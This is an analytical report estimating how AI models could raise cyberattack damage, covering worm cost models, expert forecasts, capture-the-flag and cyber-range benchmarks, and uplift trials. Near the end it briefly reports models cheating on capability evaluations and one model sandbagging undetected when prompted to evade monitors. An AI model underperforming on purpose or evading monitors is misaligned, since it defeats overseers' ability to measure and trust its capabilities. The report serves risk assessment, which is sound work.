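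It isn't always clear whether the harm from an incident exceeds $1 billion. *Who Pays?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists the costs of a data breach at the credit firm Equifax: $221.5 million in the short term, $575 million to $700 million in legal settlements, and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements. The total is at least about $1.8 billion, but more than half of it paid for better security. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. That theft transferred money from one company to the thieves, whereas an attack that stops factories and ports also destroys output and spreads the cost to firms the attackers didn't target.

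### What WannaCry and NotPetya cost

The most detailed public estimate of a rare, very large attack is in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026) by Halstead and Righetti, two of the researchers behind the $500 billion baseline. They study worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many computers, partly because the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya may be the most economically damaging cyberattacks so far. They attribute WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia.

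The only academic estimate found for NotPetya's losses with a published method is by Crosignani and colleagues. They added up the $1.8 billion in losses that eight firms outside Ukraine had reported, then compared those firms' customers and suppliers with similar companies and found a further $7.3 billion in lost revenue. The total of $9.1 billion could be too high, because competitors may have picked up some of the lost sales, or too low, because it leaves out Ukrainian companies, although about three quarters of the infected computers were in Ukraine.

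As a check, Halstead and Righetti used a Ukrainian minister's claim that the attack cost 0.5% of the country's GDP to work out a cost per infected computer, then scaled that cost by income in other countries. They trust the resulting estimate of $2.6 billion less because nobody can verify the minister's figure, and they settle on about $10 billion.

The $1 billion estimate for WannaCry is weaker and little more than an informed guess. If each of its roughly 230,000 infections had cost as much as a NotPetya infection, the total would have been about $4 billion, which they treat as an upper bound because WannaCry did less damage to each machine. A second calculation scales up a study's finding of £6 million in costs at English hospitals to about $1 billion worldwide, but the result depends heavily on the method of scaling. When they instead assume that the damage was the same share of the world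 economy as of the health service's budget, two published estimates of the health service's costs imply worldwide totals of $4.4 billion and $68 billion.

### The $100 billion worst cases

Both attacks could have been much worse. WannaCry's code contained a kill switch, which a researcher triggered about seven hours after the attack began. NotPetya's creators aimed it at Ukraine. Microsoft had released updates for the underlying flaw one or two months before each attack, so many potential victims were already safe.

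Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage from worst-case versions in several ways:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps spreading at its early rate for 2 to 13 more hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
| NotPetya costs the whole world 0.5% of GDP | $408 billion |
| NotPetya destroys 5% of the world's computers, at $500 each | $25 billion |
| Three scenarios by the insurance market Lloyd's of London | $85 billion, $159 billion and $193 billion |

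The third result appears to contain an error. Five per cent of two billion computers is 100 million, and replacing them at $500 each would cost $50 billion. The corrected figure still leaves out lost business.

The highest figures are implausible, as the report acknowledges. A worm slows down as it runs out of computers to infect, which gives defenders time to disconnect machines. Damage also grows more slowly than infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have stopped work, so losing the rest costs it comparatively little. In the Lloyd's scenarios, the cost per infected computer is about $2,600 to $2,800, while the NotPetya estimate implies more than $15,000. Halstead and Righetti conclude that worst-case versions in 2017 could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion.

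Security has improved since then. The estimate for a worm released today uses about $150 billion as a rough upper bound and $10 billion as a lower bound, though the description of the model runs gives the lower bound as $1 billion. These bounds are judgements about an event that has never happened.

### The exploit bottleneck

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Halstead and Righetti call an exploit "elite" if it needs no action by the victim, gives the attacker a high level of control, and works against software on more than 10 million systems. They argue that developing an elite exploit is harder than all the other work of building a damaging worm combined. If so, an AI model that removed this one obstacle could greatly increase the number of people able to launch such an attack.

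Their best evidence is from 2017. In April, a group called the Shadow Brokers published elite exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and kept secret, and WannaCry and NotPetya both used them within about two months. Earlier worms and current exploit prices are also evidence. Between 1998 and 2005, when software was easier to attack, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of computers. Exploit brokers now pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit. If ordinary professional hackers could write such exploits, the supply would make prices collapse.

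But the leak is also some evidence against the argument. Once the exploits were public, amateurs and small criminal groups could have used them, but none launched a major worm. Halstead and Righetti reply that the exploits were useful for only about three months, until most people had installed the updates. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show how much the rest of the work would hold back a less skilled attacker. Halstead and Righetti also accept that elite exploits may not be necessary, since other kinds of worm might cause comparable harm.

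### Capability, willingness and damage

Their model sorts attackers into five classes, TA1 to TA5, according to the most demanding operation on RAND's OC scale that each can carry out. For each class i, it multiplies capability, the chance that an actor in the class could build the worm, by willingness, the chance that at least one actor in the class would release it if able. The product is pᵢ, the yearly chance of an attack from that class. Then

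expected damage from the first worm = (1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)) × damage

The term in brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. Halstead and Righetti count only the first major worm of the year, because it might inspire imitators or prompt better defences, and they could not model either effect well.

The historical record provides a rough check. Two worms in this category caused at least $1 billion in damage between 2009 and 2025, which gives a rate of about 13% a year and an expected loss on the order of $1 billion a year. With only two events, the rate is very uncertain, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 1.5% to 45% a year. That interval assumes the events were independent, but both worms depended on the same leak, so it might be more accurate to count them as one event.

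To fill in the model, Halstead and Righetti made their own estimates and worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to run a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, who are people with high scores in past geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The first wave, in July and August 2025, had 13 superforecasters and 8 experts. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 13 superforecasters but only 4 experts. The experts were people the researchers could easily reach, and some had commented on drafts of the report.

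Respondents compared a baseline without further AI progress to a world that meets the "Elite Exploit Uplift" condition. In that world, a study at the end of 2025 finds that 25% of TA2 actors (individual professional hackers) can find vulnerabilities and write elite exploits, given access to frontier AI models and three months of full-time effort. Respondents thought there were 10,000 to 100,000 TA2 actors. By default, they were to assume that the models' weights were public and that the models had no safeguards.

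Under this condition, the model's estimate of expected damage from the first major worm rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Respondents also estimated the overall risk directly, without the model. Their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median expected damage from all worms rose to tens of billions of dollars. The report describes this rise in expected damage as two- to fivefold in one place, but elsewhere describes the increase in the direct estimates generally as three- to fivefold.

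These direct estimates imply a baseline of at least several billion dollars a year, well above the historical rate of about $1 billion. The higher baseline may be right, because a short record without a $100 billion worm will understate the average if such worms are possible. But it means that respondents based their estimates of both the baseline and the effect of AI on beliefs about events nobody has observed.

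### Where the estimates disagree

The second-wave survey shows which inputs people disagree about. Each cell below gives three median estimates, first Halstead and Righetti's, then the experts', then the superforecasters'.

| Class | Willing to release a worm | Can develop an elite exploit | Can do the rest of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1: hobbyists | 99% / 90% / 99% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% / 1% |
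| TA2: individual professionals | 85% / 85% / 99% | 0.1% / 0% / 0.5% | 8% / 0% / 7% |
| TA3: teams of ten | 4% / 60% / 90% | 6% / 1% / 25% | 33% / 5% / 50% |
| TA4: teams of 100, such as North Korea's | 4% / 57% / 18% | 33% / 27% / 70% | 100% / 55% / 95% |
| TA5: the most capable states | 3% / 35% / 5% | 95% / 94% / 95% | 100% / 98% / 99% |

Multiplying these medians through the formula gives a baseline annual chance of a worm of about 4% with the researchers' numbers, 38% with the experts' and 26% with the superforecasters'. This is a simplification, since Halstead and Righetti simulated whole ranges of values, but it shows why the estimates differ. All three groups agree that the leading states could build a worm, but the experts think it far more likely that one of those states would release it. Testing an AI model can't determine how likely that is.

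Another large uncertainty is how hard the remaining work is once an attacker has the exploit. Suppose the TA2 exploit figure rises from 0.1% to 25% and the researchers' other medians stay the same. If the rest of the work is as hard as before, p for TA2 is 25% × 8% × 85%, or 1.7%, and the yearly chance of a worm rises from about 4% to 6%. At $40 billion per worm, near the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, this adds about $0.7 billion a year in expected harm. If AI also makes the rest of the work easy, p for TA2 is 21%, the yearly chance of a worm is about 25%, and the increase is about $8 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti consider such help plausible, since a model good enough to write elite exploits would probably be good at other programming too. A test that measures only exploit development can't distinguish between these two cases, even though the estimated increases differ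 by a factor of more than ten.

The model also handles large classes awkwardly. It treats all actors in a class as equally capable, but under the uplift condition a quarter of TA2 actors succeed and the rest fail. Suppose five TA2 actors are willing to release a worm and AI makes a random quarter of the class fully capable. The chance that at least one of the five is capable is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. The model instead multiplies a capability of 25% by a willingness close to 100%, which gives about 25%. With 500 willing actors, an attack would be almost certain. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, a separate input for the number of actors might have been better.

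Other omissions could make the estimate too high. For example, the formula leaves out how AI could help defenders, who could use the same models to find and fix flaws. Halstead and Righetti expect attackers to have the advantage in the first weeks or months, because people are slow to install updates, but consider the longer-term effect ambiguous. If they are right, an annual figure based on attackers' early advantage could overstate the harm in later years.

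The survey also became outdated quickly. The median expert expected Elite Exploit Uplift in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but both forecasts came before Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was much better at developing exploits than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti now call the forecasts conservative. They do not think the condition for Elite Exploit Uplift had been met by July 2026, since nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards. However, they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would meet it.

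The report's range of $1 billion to $10 billion is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate, because within each group of estimators, the upper end of the 90% interval for expected damage is ten to a hundred times the lower end.

### Attacks on the power grid

A worm spreads by itself once released, whereas a large attack on a power grid needs many separate operations to succeed. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe, estimates that causing $100 billion in damage would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. That would be about 10,000 times more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

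This works out at about $1,000 per person affected. An older scenario by Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge is more pessimistic. In that scenario, according to Insurance Journal, 93 million people lose power at a cost of $243 billion, or about $2,600 each. The total exceeds $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Even for blackouts of similar size, the estimated loss depends heavily on assumptions about how long the blackout lasts and what else stops working.

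GovAI examines two ways to cause such a blackout: physically damaging critical equipment, and setting off a cascade of failures that the attackers then sustain. For both, the main constraint is the capacity to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, rather than a single technical bottleneck like the elite exploit. If a plan requires attackers to disable 50 targets, and each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, the whole plan has about a 0.5% chance of success. With five targets, it would have a 59% chance. Real plans could tolerate some failures, but a model that helps one person write better exploits solves only part of the problem, because attackers still have to keep many teams working towards the same moment without being discovered.

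GovAI thinks an AI system that let unskilled attackers manage all this would probably pose more serious risks in other domains. The most capable states may already be able to carry out a $100 billion attack, but fear of retaliation or escalation seems to restrain them outside active conflict. It is therefore unclear how AI help would change the risk from those states. GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed around it.

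Attacks causing $10 billion in damage appear qualitatively easier than those causing $100 billion, and GovAI suggests that they may provide more useful capability thresholds. The lower figure is also preferable statistically, because NotPetya caused about that much damage and gives analysts at least one real case to compare with their models. They have no such case at $100 billion, where the two curves fitted to Cyentia's losses differ by a factor of about 1,500, compared with about 60 at $10 billion.

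## What capture-the-flag and cyber-range results measure

Analysts estimate how much a new AI model would help attackers mostly from tests in which the model tries to hack something. What a score means depends on what evaluators tell the model at the start, how long they let it work, how many attempts they allow, and what they count as success.

### From puzzles to whole attacks

Cybench, a set of CTF tasks that several AI companies have used, contains 40 professional-level puzzles from four hacking competitions. Every puzzle has a solution, whereas a company's web server may have no flaw that an attacker can exploit.

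Other tests use flaws found in real software. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes how several of these tests work. CyberGym, for example, has 1,507 past vulnerabilities. The model reads a description of each one and has to write code that crashes the program. The crash counts only if the same code doesn't crash the repaired version.

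An attacker who can crash a program is still many steps from controlling it. ExploitBench tests more of these steps, using 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each capability it gains, out of 16, on the way to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program. This partial credit can overstate a model's usefulness to an attacker who needs code execution. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 a score of 32%, but it did not achieve code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20.

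| Test | What the model gets | What counts as success | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | A puzzle with a solution | Finding the flag | Choosing a target; linking many steps |
| CyberGym | A description of a past flaw | A crash that the repaired version survives | Discovering the flaw; controlling the program |
| ExploitBench | A description of a flaw in V8 | Share of 16 capabilities gained | Discovering the flaw; the rest of the attack |
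| FrontierCyber | Current software or hardware, and a goal | Reaching the goal | The rest of the attack; a security team |
| The Last Ones (cyber range) | Access to a simulated network | Steps completed, or all 32 | Getting in; defenders; getting paid |

Evaluators also differ in how many attempts they allow. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI counts one of its internal ranges as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeds. If a model has a 20% chance per attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. P refers to a single attempt, so an analyst needs the 20% figure.

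### Finding flaws and exploiting them

CyberGym and ExploitBench both give the model information about the flaw in advance, so they measure exploit development. An attacker who doesn't know of a flaw has to discover one first. This distinction mattered in the debate over Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and claimed a leap in both discovering flaws and developing exploits. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on a range of tests, and that its release had caused no catastrophe.

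Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI attributes part of the disagreement about the gap between the two models to the testing. Some evaluators used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and both models scored too near the maximum on several benchmarks to be distinguished.

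Epoch AI found no suitable benchmark for vulnerability discovery, so it looked at vulnerability records. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Spending could explain much of the increase, because Anthropic's programme offered defenders up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model was a large advance in exploit development, but its advantage in discovery on a fixed budget is less clear.

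In a harm model, finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate steps with separate probabilities. A criminal attacking firms that haven't installed last month's updates can use a published flaw and needs only the exploit. Someone attacking fully updated machines must also find a new flaw, so an exploit benchmark covers less of that pathway.

### Which tests still work as risk indicators

Murray and colleagues set three criteria for a risk indicator. It should be unsaturated, meaning that the best models still score well below the maximum. Independent teams should have validated it by repeating the results. It should also be relevant, meaning that a higher score implies more ability to do the harm in question.

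Anterola and colleagues applied these criteria to several tests in July 2026. They excluded Cybench because the best models solved about 93% of it. They chose The Last Ones as their main indicator and kept BountyBench, which covers a single phase of an attack, as a secondary one. They also considered the full CyberGym set a candidate because the best models succeeded on only about 20% of it.

The CyberGym figure was already out of date. Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 74%, and considers Mythos Preview to have essentially saturated the benchmark. A perfect score may not be possible, because about 5% of the tasks have descriptions too vague for a model to identify the right flaw. Anterola and colleagues' figure for BountyBench, at most 5 of 47 tasks on the first attempt, would leave plenty of room for improvement. But since the CyberGym figure went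 out of date, an analyst should run a current model on BountyBench before relying on this one.

In June, Epoch AI still counted ExploitBench among the unsaturated tests, but on September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, the company's newest flagship model, had scored 100%. Because OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that the model's training data might have included material from the test, it built a second set from 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. On this set, Astra again achieved code execution much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Contamination therefore probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, but the second set is internal to OpenAI, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

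Some newer tests are not yet saturated. Irregular, a security company, worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, describes FrontierCyber, in which models attack current, off-the-shelf products with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest category. On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%, and Astra solved nine of the ten at least once. Both tests look relevant, but Irregular controls them, which limits independent validation.

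The Last Ones is probably the most relevant of these tests for estimating P, because it covers so many consecutive steps. Anterola and colleagues noted that nobody had yet independently replicated its results. UK AISI and CAISI have since used it together, which is useful but isn't a replication by a separate team. In their tests, the most capable US models reached 28.5 of the 32 steps on average. The range can still distinguish those models from Kimi K3, but it has little room left to measure further progress by the most capable models.

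None of these tests clearly meets all three criteria today. Replacing a saturated test would also require experts who estimated uplift for a given Cybench score to make new estimates for the replacement.

### The Last Ones

AISI built The Last Ones, the corporate network that Kimi K3 attacked, with about 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections of the network. The model has to complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, without human help. This would take a human expert about 20 hours. Models can normally use up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text that they read or write) per run. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

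AISI reports both the average number of steps completed and the number of runs in which the model finished all 32 steps. The average is easy to mistake for a success rate. In AISI's first test of Mythos Preview, the model completed an average of 22 steps, or 69% of the total, but finished only three of ten runs. The other seven runs therefore ended after about 18 steps on average. Full completions are better evidence about attacks that require the whole chain. The average is some evidence about attacks that do damage earlier, such as stealing data from the first few machines.

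Skill at separate tasks doesn't guarantee that a model can complete a whole attack chain. GPT-5.4 solved 52.4% of AISI's expert-level CTF tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, but it did not finish the 32-step range The Last Ones in any of ten runs. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising a model's success rate at each step from 90% to 98% would raise its completion rate from about 3% to 52%. Fairly small improvements in reliability can therefore produce the sudden jump in completions that AISI observed in 2026.

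Steps in a cyber range vary in difficulty, and models tend to get stuck at particular ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that this pattern doesn't show whether the model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. In early attempts at the Cooling Tower range, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes for GPT-5.5. Their failures were therefore not evidence that they couldn't attack industrial controls.

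The table gives the published results for runs of up to 100 million tokens, with an exact 95% interval for each completion rate.

| Model | Released | Average steps | Full completions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 5 | 0 to 0.52 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 5 | 0 to 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0.31 |
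| Claude Mythos Preview, first test | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | 0.07 to 0.65 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | April 2026 | – | 6 of 10 | 0.26 to 0.88 |
| GPT-5.5, first report | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 0.03 to 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5, May report | April 2026 | – | 3 of 10 | 0.07 to 0.65 |
| Best US model tested by July | – | – | 7 of 10 | 0.35 to 0.93 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 0.003 to 0.45 |

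Mythos Preview appears twice because AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues pair the newer checkpoint's six completions with the 22-step average from the first test. If both figures described the same runs, the four unfinished runs would have ended after an average of only seven steps, which is unlikely for a model that completes the whole range in most attempts.

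AISI has published two counts for GPT-5.5. Its first report gave two completions in ten attempts, and its May post gave three without explaining the change. An analyst who needs a single number should use the May figure because it is more recent. The choice matters little, because a model with a true completion rate of 25% could easily produce either count.

### What ten runs can show

The intervals in the table use the Clopper–Pearson method, which keeps every completion rate that the observed count does not make too surprising. For a model that fails all n runs, the upper end of the 95% interval is

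1 − 0.025^(1/n)

With ten failures this comes to 0.31, so a model that finishes nearly a third of its runs in the long term could still fail ten times in a row. Anterola and colleagues list the success rate of models with no completions as below 0.05, but the data don't support that. To rule out a rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, evaluators would need 59 failures in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

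There is even less evidence on some older models. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 completed the range in 0 of 15 runs, but in AISI's April results only five of those runs went up to 100 million tokens, and the others stopped at 10 million. No model that AISI tested has finished the range on fewer than 30 million tokens, so the short runs provide no useful evidence about the completion rate at the full budget. The five longer runs all failed, which is compatible with a completion rate as high as 0.52.

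Small samples also make it hard to compare models. The newer Mythos checkpoint finished six of 10 runs, and the first finished three of 10. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint was also the first to complete Cooling Tower, which is further evidence that it was better. Evaluators would need about 290 runs per model to reliably distinguish a completion rate of 20% from one of 30%.

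More runs need not be expensive. AISI says a 100-million-token run costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so 59 runs would cost about $5,000 and 290 runs about $25,000. Newer models may cost more, and staff still have to check the results.

Repeating a test on one range reduces uncertainty only about that range. The interval of 0.26 to 0.88 estimates how often the newer Mythos checkpoint would finish The Last Ones if AISI repeated the test many times. The same checkpoint finished Cooling Tower half as often, and its rate on a real company's network could lie well outside the interval. Evaluators need to test on more ranges to learn how much the rate varies between networks.

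### The effect of token budgets

A completion rate also depends on when evaluators stop the run. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings of the budget, so each doubling adds a little over five percentage points on average. If an analyst used the 5% figure for attackers who can use 50 million tokens, the estimate of P would be too low by a factor of six.

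Anterola and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Folkerts and colleagues that found gains of up to 59% on The Last Ones when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of a plateau. The models would therefore probably do better with more than 100 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends treating a score as a lower bound if performance is still rising when the test ends.

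Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low token cap affects them first. AISI found that the tokens required grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would need. An hour-long task takes an agent millions of tokens, and a week-long one can take billions. Newer models also benefit more from a higher cap than older ones, so a low cap hides some of the difference between generations.

Attackers care about the cost per success, which AISI and Irregular define as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $85 per run, a model that finishes three runs in ten costs about $283 per completed attack. That is very little compared with the losses from a typical breach, so the price of tokens alone is unlikely to deter criminals from attacking networks as weak as this one. The calculation excludes the other costs of a real attack.

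### Trends in the length of cyber tasks

Evaluators also track progress with time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. AISI estimated an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI bases these estimates on its narrow tasks, which are similar to CTFs, and not on its ranges.

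In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, which implies 2.8-fold growth in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which implies nearly sixfold growth. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and in May AISI was unsure whether they marked a faster trend or an isolated jump.

The faster rate does not depend on any one model. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons on software tasks, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

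The level of the horizon is much less certain than its direction. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the low token cap. When AISI removed the cap, success rates became too high to calculate horizons.

The token budget affects both the estimated horizon and how fast it grows from model to model. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about two hours to 14, according to AISI. The longest task in the suite took 12 hours as of May, so the higher figure may be an extrapolation. Over the past year's models, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. For example, a horizon that doubles every four months would double every two and a half months if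 the trend were 60% steeper.

A longer horizon does not necessarily lead to more harm. If a model can work alone for eight hours instead of four, some attacks will need less human labour, but P may barely change on a pathway where the four-hour model was already good enough. P may also stay low where attackers fail mainly because somebody notices them.

### What a real network adds

Completion rates from undefended ranges don't account for the chance of getting caught. Suppose a real company had a 2% chance of detecting and shutting out the intruder at each of the 32 steps. An attacker would then get through all the steps 52% of the time, or 19% if the chance were 5%. A model that finishes 60% of its runs in the range would succeed in about 31% of attempts at the lower detection rate and 12% at the higher one. These detection rates are invented, but even modest defences could reduce the success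 rate severalfold.

Defenders also make repeated attempts less useful. At a completion rate of 10%, ten independent runs on a range have a 65% chance of at least one success. On a real network, the first failure may lead the company to change its passwords and close the route the attacker used.

A real network may have no path to full takeover like the one AISI built into The Last Ones, or it may have several that nobody knows about. It may also have thousands of machines instead of 20, which gives an attacker more flaws to exploit but makes it harder to find anything valuable.

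Taking over the network also doesn't earn a criminal any money. A ransomware gang still has to find the files that matter, lock them in a way the victim can't easily undo, negotiate a payment, and launder it. How much this matters for an estimate depends on what h covers, since an attack can cause heavy losses even if the criminals earn nothing.

Cheating can inflate scores even before an analyst considers defences. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model obtains a flag through a fault in the test instead of a flaw in the target, the success won't carry over to a real attack.

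There is little direct evidence on how models perform against active defenders. In April, AISI announced plans for ranges with monitoring, software that detects intruders on individual machines, and real-time incident response, but its blog listed no results from them as of October 2026. Irregular's shorter challenges provide some indirect evidence. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100% of the time on vulnerability research and exploitation, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, which in security usually means avoiding detection, the two models scored 52% and 51%. This suggests that stealth doesn't necessarily improve with exploit development, but the set has only 22 challenges across three areas, so the evasion result rests on few tasks.

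Evidence about hardened targets, which have strong built-in protections, is mixed. Irregular found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". However, OpenAI reports that in expert-led tests Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and that it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. Both findings can be true because the evaluators used different targets and may have defined "hardened" differently. Neither evaluation involved a security team that watches for intruders and responds, so they don't fill the gap that AISI's planned ranges are meant to address.

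### Why tests may also understate ability

Ranges are easier than real networks because they lack defenders, but other features of the tests lower models' scores. Besides the token caps, AISI uses a simple scaffold (the software that lets a model run commands and keep track of its work) for its narrow tasks, which it acknowledges lowers success rates. Attackers with time to spare could build better tools for one kind of target. They could also train open-weight models further, whereas AISI did not try to get the best performance from the ones it tested.

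The models in these ranges also work alone. A criminal who sees a model stall at step 11 can spend an hour solving the problem and then hand the work back. For attackers with some skill, the relevant success rate is that of the person and the model together, which autonomous runs do not measure. A model that never completed a range on its own could therefore still help these attackers considerably.

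A model might also deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without detection when testers pushed it to evade their monitors. Because the findings come largely from tests with such instructions, they are not evidence that Astra held back in its cyber evaluations, but they make a surprisingly low score somewhat harder to trust.

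Attackers can also choose their targets. If one firm in fifty has a network as weak as The Last Ones, a gang that can scan thousands of firms with little effort will concentrate on the weak ones. Its success rate could then be much higher than it would be against an average firm.

Whether range results understate or overstate the danger therefore depends on the pathway. A small business with old software and no overnight network monitoring is fairly close to the range's conditions, so a capped, unassisted run may well understate what a competent criminal could achieve there once inside. A bank with a round-the-clock security team is much further from those conditions, so the same completion rate could greatly overstate the danger.

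## Converting test results into changes in attack numbers and success rates

Analysts can convert test scores, which describe AI models, into N, P and h, which describe attackers and their victims, in three ways. They can treat a model's completion rate on a cyber range as P, ask experts what attackers would achieve with a model of that ability, or measure how people perform with and without AI.

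| Method | What it can supply | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Range completion rate | P | Attackers succeed against real networks as often as the model does on the range |
| Expert elicitation | N, P and h | Specialists can infer what attackers would achieve from the tasks a model can solve |
| Human uplift study | P for particular steps; time saved per attempt | Participants and tasks resemble real attackers and targets |

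### Using the range rate as P

Anterola and colleagues use the cyber-range success rate directly for two pathways: ransomware and data theft against larger firms by attackers in their middle tier (AT3). The newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs on The Last Ones, so they set the success rate of AI-enabled attempts at 0.60.

Other evaluators with access to the range can repeat such a measurement, but the result applies to real attacks only under the range's conditions. The range doesn't measure N, the number of attempts, so Anterola and colleagues assume that AI increases it by 10% on both pathways.

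This method can give odd results for weaker models. GPT-5.5 finished two of ten runs in its first test, a success rate of 0.20, but the baseline success rate for the same pathways is 0.50. A gang that already succeeds half the time would not hand its attacks to a model that succeeds a fifth of the time. Anterola and colleagues avoid the contradiction by applying the AI figure only to the extra attempts that AI makes possible, which might come from less skilled newcomers. However, this ignores any help AI gives existing gangs, whose success rate stays at 0.50 however good the model is.

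### Measuring people with and without AI

Human uplift studies measure what a person and a model can do together, which autonomous test runs don't measure. Murray and colleagues consider these studies ideal but costly and sometimes infeasible. For example, nobody can run a realistic trial with the elite state hackers of tier OC5. Trials also cover only existing models, while a company setting a threshold needs to know what a future model would do.

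Much of the cost comes from the number of participants. If 20% of people complete a task without AI and 40% with it, researchers need about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the success rates are 5% and 10%, they need about 430 in each group, even though AI doubles the success rate in both cases.

Results from trials in biology can be hard to interpret. Anterola and colleagues describe a RAND study that found no statistically significant difference between plans for biological attacks made with a language model and plans made with only the internet. This result rules out only effects large enough for the trial to detect. In Anthropic's trials with experts, Claude Opus 4 improved scores on laboratory protocols by a factor of 1.82. Claude Opus 4.5 improved them by a factor of 1.97, just below the warning level of 2 that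 the company had set in advance. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so Opus 4.5 may not have been better than Opus 4, and the true effect of Opus 4.5 may have been above 2.

If AI doubles the success rate at one step of an attack, P, the chance that the whole attack succeeds, doubles only if the chances at the other steps stay the same. Analysts can use time savings to estimate the change in N, the number of attempts. Murray and colleagues estimate that a ransomware group spends about five working days per attempt, averaged over quick failures and completed attacks. If a trial found that AI cut this to four days, the same staff could make 25% more attempts, provided that only working time limited them.

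### How nine experts estimated uplift

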